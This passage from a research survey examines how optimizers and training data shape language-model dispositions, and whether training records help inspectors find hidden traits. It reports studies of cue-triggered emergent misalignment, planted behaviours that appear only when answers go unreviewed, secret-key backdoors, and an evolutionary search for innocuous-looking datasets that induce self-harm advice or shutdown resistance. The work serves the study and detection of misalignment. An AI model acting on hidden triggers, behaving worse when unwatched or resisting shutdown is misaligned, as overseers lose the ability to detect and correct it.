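The optimizer also affects the order in which a network with several layers learns patterns. Ordinary gradient descent tends to learn the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later, which researchers call a simplicity bias. In a two-layer linear network, it learns a pattern of strength s in time proportional to 1/s. A simplified Muon learns all the patterns at once and at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker ones first.

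Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained networks with different optimizers on the same images of handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each image, and the pixel's position also revealed the digit. After training, they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain update rule applied to batches, followed the handwritten digit more often than the pixel. The network trained with Muon followed the pixel more often.

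The optimizer alone does not reliably predict which network will rely less on the pixel, because an optimizer's effect depends on the data. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger pattern, SGD learned it sooner, and Muon then did better than SGD on images without the pixel. A record of the model's training would therefore have to describe both the optimizer and the data.

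Models trained with Muon can also fail to learn structure that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to continue sequences of numbers around a circle from 1 to 8, in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The model trained with SGD could also continue sequences in steps of −2, which were not in its training data, almost as well as in steps of 2, but the model trained with Muon could not. The researchers think this is because Muon trains all the attention heads at once, so related skills end up in different heads. Controlling the order in which the weights learned fixed the problem, but presenting the data in a planned order did not.

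A network's choice between digit and pixel resembles the agent's choice between coin and screen edge in the video-game experiment that Hubinger discusses. But these networks label images or continue sequences, while the agent moved through a world, so the results are about features and generalization rather than goals. The networks are also tiny, and nobody yet knows how to train very large models with plain SGD, so developers don't face this exact choice of optimizer.

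The optimizer can also affect how much data order matters. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained networks on one pair of digits after another. The network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair. Shampoo, an optimizer that takes into account how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, preserved some accuracy on earlier pairs. Reducing Adam's learning rate did not close the gap. The researchers argue that developers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for their speed. They acknowledge that redesigning the network might achieve the same results, but note that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model cannot do this.

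### Equal errors with different predictions

A test that measures only average error can miss the optimizer's influence. If the right answer is 10, forecasts of 9 and 11 are equally wrong but differ by 2. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in forecasts of how much large American companies' share prices would fluctuate the next day. They trained four kinds of network with SGD, Adam and Muon, 13 times for each combination, and compared their predictions on 564,795 held-out observations.

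Unlike Mutlu, they measured how much repeated runs of the same recipe differ. Let W_A be the typical distance between the predictions of two runs with optimizer A, W_B the same for optimizer B, and C the typical distance between a run with A and a run with B. Their ratio is

R = C / ((W_A + W_B)/2).

For the simplest kind of network, runs trained with Adam differed from each other by 0.0400, and runs trained with Muon by 0.0119. Runs trained with different optimizers differed by 0.0539, which is 2.08 times the average of those two figures (R = 2.08). For transformers, R was only 1.13, and the difference between optimizers was no longer clear when the researchers divided by the larger of the two within-optimizer figures (W_A and W_B) instead of their average.

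A stricter test used the same starting weights and data order for both optimizers in each comparison. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two optimizers' predictions diverged 1.3 to 7.8 times further than those from repeated runs with either optimizer. The exception was again Adam against Muon in transformers, the comparison most relevant to language models. Across the comparisons, predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, although the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%.

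The researchers tuned the learning rate and weight decay (the steady shrinking of weights towards zero) separately for each optimizer, so these figures compare whole optimizer settings rather than update rules alone. Share prices are also very noisy, and simple linear models did about as well as the networks, so many different functions could have the same error. Still, when the researchers used the forecasts to choose shares, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% between portfolios with similar returns for their risk. This variation came from different error patterns, not from different goals about trading.

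### The regions that AdamW and Muon reach

Low-loss paths can show whether two optimizers reach separate groups of solutions. If AdamW converges with weight decay λ, no weight in the solution can exceed 1/λ in size. With Muon, the same limit applies to the largest singular value of each matrix. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the perfect solutions within each limit.

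In a two-layer network with enough neurons, the solutions within AdamW's limit provably form a single connected set, as do those within Muon's. Whether the two sets touch depends on the data and the strength of the weight decay. If they do not touch, a path of perfect solutions still connects them, but it has to go outside both limits. No such path exists in a constructed example with only two hidden neurons, where every route from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution reaches a loss of at least ½.

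They also trained GPT-2-type language models with 30 to 50 million weights and connected them after aligning their neurons. Straight lines between models trained with the same optimizer had barriers of about 0.2 to 0.45, but adding a single bend reduced them to 0.06 or less. The loss also stayed low along a bent path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, between 3.48 and 3.55 at the points shown.

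The weights changed steadily along that path. Zhang and colleagues tracked the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.03, while four equal values give 4. In the layer they examined, the stable rank rose from about 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end. The two optimizers left different weights in models that predicted text almost equally well. Like other low-loss paths that are not straight, this one is only weak evidence that the models share dispositions.

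Differences of this kind can affect later training. Qu and colleagues pretrained two language models with 561 million weights on the same educational web text, one with Adam and one with Muon, and then fine-tuned copies of each on Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better.

| Pretrained with | Fine-tuned with Adam | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
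| Adam | 14.95 | 15.13 |
| Muon | 14.84 | 14.38 |

Each model did better when fine-tuned with the same optimizer used in its pretraining. The gaps were smaller when the researchers froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones. They suspect that an unfamiliar optimizer disrupts what the model has already learned. A buyer planning to fine-tune one of these models would benefit from knowing its pretraining optimizer, but could also find the better choice by trying both. It might also be possible to identify the optimizer from the weights alone, since the stable rank of the attention layers was notably higher in the model pretrained with Muon.

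## Dispositions that current behaviour does not show

A training record is more useful when nobody would think of the test that matters. A buyer can find out which optimizer suits a model by trying several, because there are only a few. But without the documents about Ducky, few buyers would tell a model to talk like a rubber duck and then complain to it about a friend. Hahm and colleagues ran the same experiment with two more invented characters, and their controls show how much a reader of the documents could have predicted.

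### Traits that documents link

Like Ducky, each of the other characters has two traits. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees, and Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. One of Google's Gemini models wrote the documents about each character in six styles, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. As with Ducky, the second trait appeared in none of the answers after training on the documents alone, but it appeared in up to 93% of answers after fine-tuning on the first trait.

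The second trait might have appeared after any further training. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the Qwen model on similar traits that the documents did not describe, such as a love of eagles or cats instead of owls. The second trait then appeared in 0% to 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after fine-tuning on the trait the documents did describe. A buyer who tried fine-tuning a model in one or two ways before choosing it could easily have missed the second trait.

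Someone who had read the documents would have known which traits belonged together, but could still have predicted the model's behaviour wrongly. When the researchers reversed the procedure by fine-tuning on the second trait, the first appeared in 100% of answers for Acaciawl and 97% for Quanquer, but in none for Ducky. One possible reason is that the answers discouraging friendship were written in an ordinary style, so training on them also taught the model not to sound like a duck.

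The documents were also more explicit than most text. For Acaciawl, the researchers told Gemini to present the two preferences as going together and to add that anyone who prefers another animal does not love acacias. Links learned from ordinary web pages may be weaker, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links form in realistic pretraining.

A model can also combine links from separate documents. The researchers added 1,000 documents that connected each character's second trait to a third. Ducky's documents described an AI that wants the user to itself and so recommends whisky as a birthday present for school classmates, hoping to cause trouble. No document mentioned both whisky and the rubber-duck style. After fine-tuning on the style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers. The corresponding figures for Quanquer and Acaciawl were 71% and 100%.

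Searching the documents for rubber ducks would therefore turn up the hostility to friendship, but finding the whisky would take a second search. Such searches multiply quickly in a large collection. If every trait were linked to ten others, two steps could lead to 100 traits and three to 1,000. Most of those links might have no effect on the model.

A reader who found the right link could act on it. Hahm and colleagues first trained the model to make the second trait's answers less likely, and later fine-tuning on the first trait no longer brought out the second. This worked for all three characters, but only because they already knew which answers to suppress.

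### Misalignment that depends on a cue

A model can behave well in ordinary tests and badly elsewhere without being trained on documents about a strange character. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which produced emergent misalignment, and then tried to repair it by fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. On eight standard questions, misaligned answers fell to about 0.1%. When told to write its answers as Python strings, which resembled the original programming data, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none under the same instruction.

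The 0.41% rate is weak evidence by itself because it represents only about ten answers. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question from each of three fine-tuned models. The effect was much larger when they mixed good and bad examples in one dataset instead of training on them in turn. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the Python instruction. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

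The cue that triggers misaligned answers depends on the fine-tuning data. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

One of these experiments also qualifies a finding from the original work on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found that training on insecure code did not cause misalignment when the users in the examples asked for such code, for instance for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on the same examples and put a note about preparing class materials around each test question. The note raised the share of misaligned answers from almost zero to 7.1%. For GPT-4o the share was only 0.3%, so training on these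 examples was not equally safe for both models.

Dubiński and colleagues argue that someone who does not know the bad data is unlikely to guess the cue. Someone who had seen the poisonous recipes would surely try a question about fish, but other cues are harder to derive from the data. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples that normally lead it to call itself Hitler, and added to each the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The persona mostly disappeared without the instruction and appeared almost every time with it. It also often appeared when they told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. Under some instructions, models that differed only in their seed adopted the persona anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time.

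Whether a repair appears to work can depend on a detail that few records would mention. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, most of the effect came from a difference in answer length. With the lengths evened out, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### Pretraining on stories about AI

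These experiments changed models that had already finished pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied the training data about AI. Some models trained on extra documents in which an AI system faced a dilemma and behaved well, and others trained on documents about AI systems that behaved badly. One model trained on ordinary data with most discussion of AI filtered out. All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

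The test consisted of dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before and after post-training. After post-training, the test also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Change to the data | Before post-training | After post-training |
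|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI added in the last 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI added in mid-training | 67% | 42% |
| Badly behaved AI added in the last 1% | 74% | 43% |

The gap between 34% and 9% shows that pretraining can have effects that identical post-training does not remove. Memorised answers do not fully explain the gap, because it was still 31% against 7% on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. But anyone who has the two finished models can find the gap by asking them the questions, so it is not a reason to keep a record.

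Before post-training, the model with stories about badly behaved AI added throughout its training data chose the misaligned action more often than the model with unchanged data. After post-training, it chose that action much less often than the other model. A developer who tested both before post-training would have picked the wrong one to train further. A developer who relied on the training record would probably have made the same mistake, since few people would expect millions of stories about treacherous AI to improve a model.

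Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained early on stories of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of that behaviour later. The models given such stories only near the end finished worse than the model trained on unchanged data, which would fit. However, they were given only about a tenth as many tokens of these stories as the models that got them early, so timing may not be the whole explanation. The researchers did not repeat the runs with other seeds because each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on a top-end chip, so some of the pattern could be chance.

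### Equal scores before the same further training

A cleaner comparison than these mixed results would use models that match on ordinary tests and differ only after further training. Mutlu's digit classifiers had matching accuracy and different internal activity, but they had no safety training that could be lost. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a half-trained language model with about a billion weights and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different source. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on "safety text", which consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests.

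At this point the web copy and the safety copy were within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability, and the safety copy was never ahead. The researchers then trained both to give more helpful answers, using the same 60,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The measure they cared about was erosion:

erosion = refusal rate before this training − refusal rate after it.

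Refusal fell 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. The gap also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy.

Two further copies were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. On one set of unsafe questions, the copy trained on the safety text last lost 34.8 points and the other lost 50.7, so a list of the data would not have been enough to predict the losses. Searching the data for refusals would not have helped either, since a copy trained on essays about how AI should behave had more refusal language in its data than the safety copy and gained no consistent protection.

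The effect shrinks as the last batch becomes a smaller share of the training data. When the researchers added the same 500 million tokens after 49 billion tokens of training, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal. After 504 billion it preserved 3.0, and after 4 trillion about 0.5. A fully trained model might therefore need a much larger final batch. Some models do get one. Instella-MoE's mid-training covered about 100 billion tokens, or 1.4% of what came before. Lu and colleagues want developers to report the last data a model was trained on along with its scores. However, the copy trained on the safety text also refused more harmless requests.

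The theory in Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, helps to explain how models with equal scores can learn at different speeds. Let S be the probability that a model gives the wanted kind of answer, such as a refusal. In the simplest case, with one prompt and answers one token long, a small training step changes S in proportion to

S(1 − S) × [(a − b)·p − S Σa² + (1 − S) Σb²].

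Here a is the model's distribution over the wanted answers, b is its distribution over the unwanted ones, and p is the distribution of answers in the new training data.

Suppose two models each refuse 1% of the time, and both spread their other answers evenly over 100 tokens. The first always refuses with the same token, and the second uses ten different tokens equally often. Both are then trained on refusals that all use the first model's token. The term in square brackets is about 1.0 for the first model and 0.11 for the second, so the first begins learning to refuse about nine times as fast, even though a test that counted refusals would score both at 1%.

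Huang and colleagues call one consequence "rehearsal priming". If a model learns to behave well and later training undoes this, the model relearns good behaviour faster than it first learned it. They observed this in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of a model's answers. The earlier training is part of the model's history, but in the example with two models, the difference between them is visible in the probabilities of the rare refusals.

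### Finding the traits without the record

The general reply to the case for training records is that a disposition hidden from some tests may show up when the same weights are examined in other ways. Instructions like the rubber-duck one exposed all three characters without any fine-tuning, although the wording mattered. When the Quanquer model was told in three different ways that it loved quantum mechanics, it expressed the wish to conquer humanity in 58%, 62% and 21% of its answers.

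Hahm and colleagues also used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They took the average activity during answers that showed the first trait, subtracted the average during answers that did not, and added the difference to the model's activity as it answered new questions. The second trait appeared in up to 60% of answers for Acaciawl, 90% for Quanquer and 70% for Ducky. It still appeared after they removed the part of the added activity that pointed directly towards the second trait. These are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, each tested on only ten answers, so they probably overstate how well the method would work on a new model.

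Both methods start from the first trait. An inspector who has never heard of Ducky still has to think of rubber ducks.

A model's training history can help predict how fast it will learn, even when its current behaviour does not. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of a small Qwen model on a game with two buttons. One copy earned rewards for pressing the right sequence, while the other received the same rewards at the same moments, whatever it pressed. In all eight pairs, the copy that had controlled its rewards later learned a new game faster, even on targets where it started out behind.

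Schulz forecast these differences before the second round of training, without using the record of rewards. The forecast used each copy's current answers and its Jacobian, a table of how much each output would change if each weight changed slightly. For the four versions of the new game, the predicted advantages were 3.1 to 5.4 points, and the actual ones were 3.3 to 5.4. When Schulz gave both copies the same Jacobian and kept only their different answers, the predicted advantage almost disappeared, which shows that the information was in the weights and hardly at all in the answers. Schulz trained only 37.7 million weights on a toy game, and this kind of forecast may be much harder for a large model.

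There is similar evidence about sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), models from the same base gave in on different questions after different post-training. Forecasts of which questions a final model would give in on were often better when they used the internal activity of earlier checkpoints as well as their behaviour. Internal activity added almost nothing for the last checkpoint before the final model, whose behaviour already predicted these questions well.

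The most direct attempt to build a test on this idea is limited-parameter fine-tuning. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, show a model plain examples of a suspected behaviour but let training adjust only a small, random share of the weights it would normally adjust. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need less change to show it everywhere. The score is

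R = e(p) / e(1),

where e(p) is how strongly the behaviour appears after training a share p of those weights, and e(1) is how strongly it appears after training all of them. If the two strengths are 32 and 50, R is 0.64.

The researchers built five models that behaved badly only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. One failed to warn users of obvious dangers. Each model had a control that always behaved well. Ten standard ways of tricking a model into revealing itself did not distinguish the models from their controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished all five, even without knowledge of the instructions that triggered the behaviour. The share has to be right, because with too few weights neither the model nor its control learns anything, and with too many both learn quickly.

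The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search through a huge number of prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The method could also distinguish seven AuditBench models, which have planted behaviours, from the ordinary model they came from, although the researchers had picked models that showed their behaviour fairly clearly.

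Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. The method also needs examples of the behaviour, so it can only test for something an inspector already suspects. An inspector without Ducky's documents would have to think of testing for hostility to friendship. That is much easier than also guessing the rubber duck, because someone might worry about hostility to friendship anyway.

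When further training is planned, a trial run may be even simpler. A buyer of Lu and colleagues' models could copy each one, run the helpfulness training and count the refusals. A developer who releases weights publicly has a harder task, because strangers will fine-tune the model on data the developer has never seen.

### When a record would be indispensable

In all these cases, the record mainly helps an inspector decide where to look. After that, the model's own answers are better evidence than the documents, which did not show that the link to Ducky's duck style would work in only one direction. A record can add only what an inspection has missed, so it adds little about a trait the inspector has already brought out.

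The value of the hint depends on how long the search would take without it. At the 45% rate under the rubber-duck instruction, ten independent answers would all miss Ducky's hostility to friendship only about once in 400 tries. An inspector who combined 10,000 possible instructions with 1,000 questions and took ten answers to each combination would need 100 million answers. That is a lot of computing but feasible, and it will find the trait if the list includes something like the rubber-duck instruction. Rarer behaviour takes more answers to find. At the 0.41% rate that remained in the repaired GPT-4o, an inspector who already had the right prompt would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

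Such a search will not find an arbitrary trigger phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token phrases. If the training data contains the phrase next to the bad behaviour, someone reading the data may find it in an afternoon. Even then, the training record is necessary only if examining the weights also fails. Fine-tuning a limited number of parameters might reveal the behaviour without the phrase, which could be enough to reject the model but not to work out when the behaviour would appear.

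An inspector needs the training record when no search, reading of the weights or trial run within their means would reveal a disposition, and the record contains a clue they can recognise. None of the experiments here meets both conditions, because the researchers knew what they had planted and did not compare inspectors who had the record with inspectors who had the same resources but no record. The clearest candidate is the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues proved to be undetectable from the weights and the training data. Whoever plants it holds a secret key that activates it. A complete history would include the key, because it was used in producing the weights, but the person who planted the backdoor is unlikely to write it down for a buyer.

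## Predicting dispositions from the training data

A trigger phrase next to the bad behaviour is easy to recognise, but training data can also change a model's dispositions without any obvious clue. For example, after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that a dataset of business skills had made the model more dishonest. Researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets until Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 6,575 in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*.

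### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

Each dataset in the collection has about 150 questions and answers and makes a model trained on it more likely to show one of eight behaviours. Four are dangerous: recommending self-harm, encouraging drink-driving, threatening the user and resisting shutdown. The other four are odd: talking like someone from the nineteenth century, becoming distressed at criticism, pushing academic careers and siding with an alien civilisation against humanity.

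One dataset contains sensible answers to questions about thickening a beef stew, fixing a printer and who designed the Hagia Sophia. After fine-tuning on it, the small model Qwen3-1.7B told a user who was considering self-harm that doing it once or twice was generally fine. Only 5 of the model's 80 test answers showed any sign of this behaviour. Three GPT-5.6 models read the dataset, and none guessed the behaviour.

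Ye and colleagues found many of the datasets by evolution. A language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets, another wrote the datasets, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on each one. They scored each description by

F = b^0.8 × e^0.2,

where b is how harmless and ordinary the data looked to model judges and e is how strongly the fine-tuned model showed the behaviour. A subtle dataset with b = 0.95 and e = 0.2 scores 0.70, while a blatant one with b = 0.5 and e = 0.8 scores 0.55. The best descriptions survived, a model made small edits to them, and the cycle repeated for 40 generations. This took about 190,000 fine-tuning runs.

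They also used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite the answers in real training data, rewarding it more the more a rewritten answer would push Qwen3-1.7B towards the behaviour. The remaining datasets came from subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from a "teacher" model to a "student" through data that never mentions the trait. The researchers told a teacher to adopt the behaviour, had it answer ordinary questions, and discarded every answer that hinted at the behaviour. For only a few datasets, they instead selected the existing answers that this instruction made most probable.

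The search produced 9,119 candidates. Claude Opus 4.8, which had not been used in the search, then judged the fine-tuned models' answers again. A dataset stayed in the collection if its model scored above the plausible range for the original Qwen3-1.7B and at least three answers showed the behaviour. To measure how surprising each dataset was, the researchers asked the three GPT-5.6 models to pick its behaviour from the list of eight. All three chose the wrong behaviour for 20% of the datasets in the collection.

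### Guesses by researchers and by a frontier model

People were not much better at guessing. Ye and colleagues showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check made 168 guesses in total. Fine-tuning had often brought out several of the eight behaviours, so a guess counted as correct if it named any one that had appeared.

| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
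|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the data brought out | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour the search had aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Ye and colleagues consider the researchers' lead over chance to be within the margin of uncertainty on both measures. The 86% is also less impressive than it looks, because 43 of the 64 datasets made the model resist shutdown, and always giving that answer would have scored at least 67%, more than the human experts did. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted shutdown resistance in 64 of the 82 trials in which it missed the intended behaviour, and was correct in 44 of them. The 57% is better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could detect something specific in the data.

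None of these figures shows how often predictions about ordinary training data would be correct, because the search favoured datasets with effects that model judges had failed to predict. For the human study, the researchers also chose equal numbers of datasets identified by none, one, two and all three of the GPT-5.6 models, and a different mix would have given a different score.

In other ways the test was easier than real life. Participants knew that every dataset had a side effect and that it was on a list of eight. They could not answer "none", an option that Ye and colleagues had dropped when testing models as guessers because the models chose it too often. The study therefore did not measure false alarms, which would matter in practice. If 10 of a company's 1,000 datasets had a serious side effect, and a reader caught 6 of them but also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 990, only 6 of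 about 56 alarms would be real.

Some of the effects are also fragile. When the researchers later retrained models on 540 datasets from an extended collection, only 66% again showed the intended behaviour clearly enough to meet a stricter standard. They had introduced this standard because, for some behaviours, models fine-tuned on random samples of ordinary data could pass the original one. Nobody could have predicted such an effect from anything distinctive about the dataset.

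The search used only one small model, but 72% of the datasets also produced their behaviour in all five other models tested. This figure was 84% for datasets whose behaviour the GPT-5.6 models had identified and 53% for datasets whose behaviour none of them had identified. The unidentified behaviours may be weaker effects of the data, but they may also depend more on the model being trained, which a reader of the data does not see.

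### Data2Behavior

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use the base model to make the forecast. They call the task Data2Behavior, and their method works as follows:

1. Run every training example through the base model, without training it, and record the internal activity at the last token in each layer.
2. Average these records over the dataset to get a vector h for each layer.
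3. Ask the base model test questions while adding αh to its activity in each layer, where α is a number that sets the strength.
4. Take the share of answers that show the behaviour as the forecast.

The average activity might carry faint traces of whatever training would teach the model, and adding it might make those traces visible. Wang and colleagues tested this on subliminal datasets that favoured a particular animal, person or place without mentioning it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each one when asked for its favourite.

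| Hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

As baselines, the researchers searched the data for keywords and asked GPT-4o to judge its meaning, but neither detected anything. Adding random activity instead of h gave rates below 2%. A tougher baseline, predicting that fine-tuning will change nothing, would have been wrong by 46 percentage points on average, compared with 40.5 for the method.

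The method did no better on safety. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of adversarial prompts before fine-tuning and to between 41.85% and 47.85% after fine-tuning on four different datasets. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change. But they correctly identified the riskier dataset in both pairs that the researchers compared.

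Even these results may overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A real forecaster would have to choose α before any fine-tuned model existed. For one of the safety datasets, the true figure was 44.85%, and the forecast was 46.9% with α = 1, 52.1% with α = 2 and 1.1% with α = 3, by which point the model was producing nonsense.

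The failure on New York City probably has little to do with the hidden preference, because fine-tuning on comparison data without that preference cut the city's share even further, to 0.8%. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar instability. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on data with no preference for any animal, its favourite animals still shifted, and the animals it had named most often at the start fluctuated most (r = 0.83 in one setting and 0.87 in another). The base model's answers could therefore be used to predict how much a preference would fluctuate, but the shifts had no consistent direction.

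The main advantage of Data2Behavior is speed. It took about a tenth to a quarter as much computing time as the fine-tuning whose effects it was meant to predict.

### Screening data with persona vectors

Persona vectors make it possible to score single examples. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that goes with a trait, such as sycophancy or "evil". Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers use these vectors to find fine-tuning data that would bring out a trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as

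score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

Here v is the persona vector, x is a prompt, y is the answer in the training data, y′ is the answer the base model itself would give, and a is the activation in one layer. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (3, 4) for the training answer and (2, 1) for the model's own answer. The difference is (1, 3), so the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. If the base model would already give the training answer, the score is zero even if the answer is evil, because training on it would teach the model little. The same example can therefore score high for one base model and low for another.

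Kowal and colleagues compared persona scores with influence functions, which estimate how each training example changes the weights. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. Persona scores worked better than influence functions when the flawed data resembled the test questions, as bad medical advice did, but were less reliable when the flaws were mistakes in school mathematics. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with persona scores and 1,161 seconds with influence functions. Leaving out y′ reduced the persona score time to 57 seconds but sometimes missed the harmful examples entirely.

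The shortcut did best on real data, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on the 5% of conversations that scored safest produced the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

A developer can use such a ranking to decide which examples to drop, but it does not predict how evil the model will be after training on the rest.

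### The same data in different models

Someone who reads only a dataset has to make the same forecast for every model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, show how wrong this can be for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models on the same 13 datasets with the same settings, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. If a model behaved badly at a rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its shift was

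Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

A rise from 20% to 60% counts as a shift of 0.5 because it is half of the largest possible increase. Averaged over the datasets, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so some of its shift may reflect damage rather than misalignment. Each combination of model and dataset had only one run, but random variation between seeds is unlikely to explain such a wide range of averages over 13 datasets.

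A mismatch between the fine-tuning method and the model's architecture may explain why Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. The researchers trained small sets of added weights, which reached the attention layers of the other models, but only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers have ordinary attention. A training record could accurately list the same data and settings for all eight models, but a forecaster would also need to know each model's architecture.

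Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its shift, so size alone is a poor guide to how a model will react to a new dataset. Their result may be compatible with the size trend that Schreiber and Goldstein reported, because that trend depended on a few very large models and the largest model in the newer study has only 70 billion weights. That model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the second-largest average shift across the 13 datasets, although insecure code had not significantly misaligned it in the earlier study.

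The choice of behaviour to forecast also matters. In this study, models fine-tuned on insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues made standard, yet their shift towards discrimination was 0.18. When two fine-tuned models had identical scores on the standard questions, the largest difference between them on any one behaviour was typically 0.28.

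### Predictors in the base model, the data and the settings

The base model's activations on a question can help predict how a fine-tuned model will answer it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the base model's activations on each test question pointed in 150 random directions. They then fitted a linear formula that used these measurements to predict the safety of the answers after fine-tuning. The formula explained between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions. They also found that which questions went wrong depended on the fine-tuning dataset, so the base model alone does not determine the outcome. Fitting the formula requires test scores from a fine-tuned model, so this method cannot replace the first training run.

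Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the narrow dataset fell. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, none gave a clearly safer model at the same or lower loss. How thoroughly a model learns flawed data may therefore predict misalignment better than the exact schedule does, though a forecaster has to estimate the final loss before training.

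Data quality can also mislead a forecaster. Zhang and colleagues made two datasets from chemistry questions on a public website, one with the answers that users had rated highest and the other with those they had rated lowest. Training on the low-rated answers caused more misalignment, but training on the high-rated answers also caused some.

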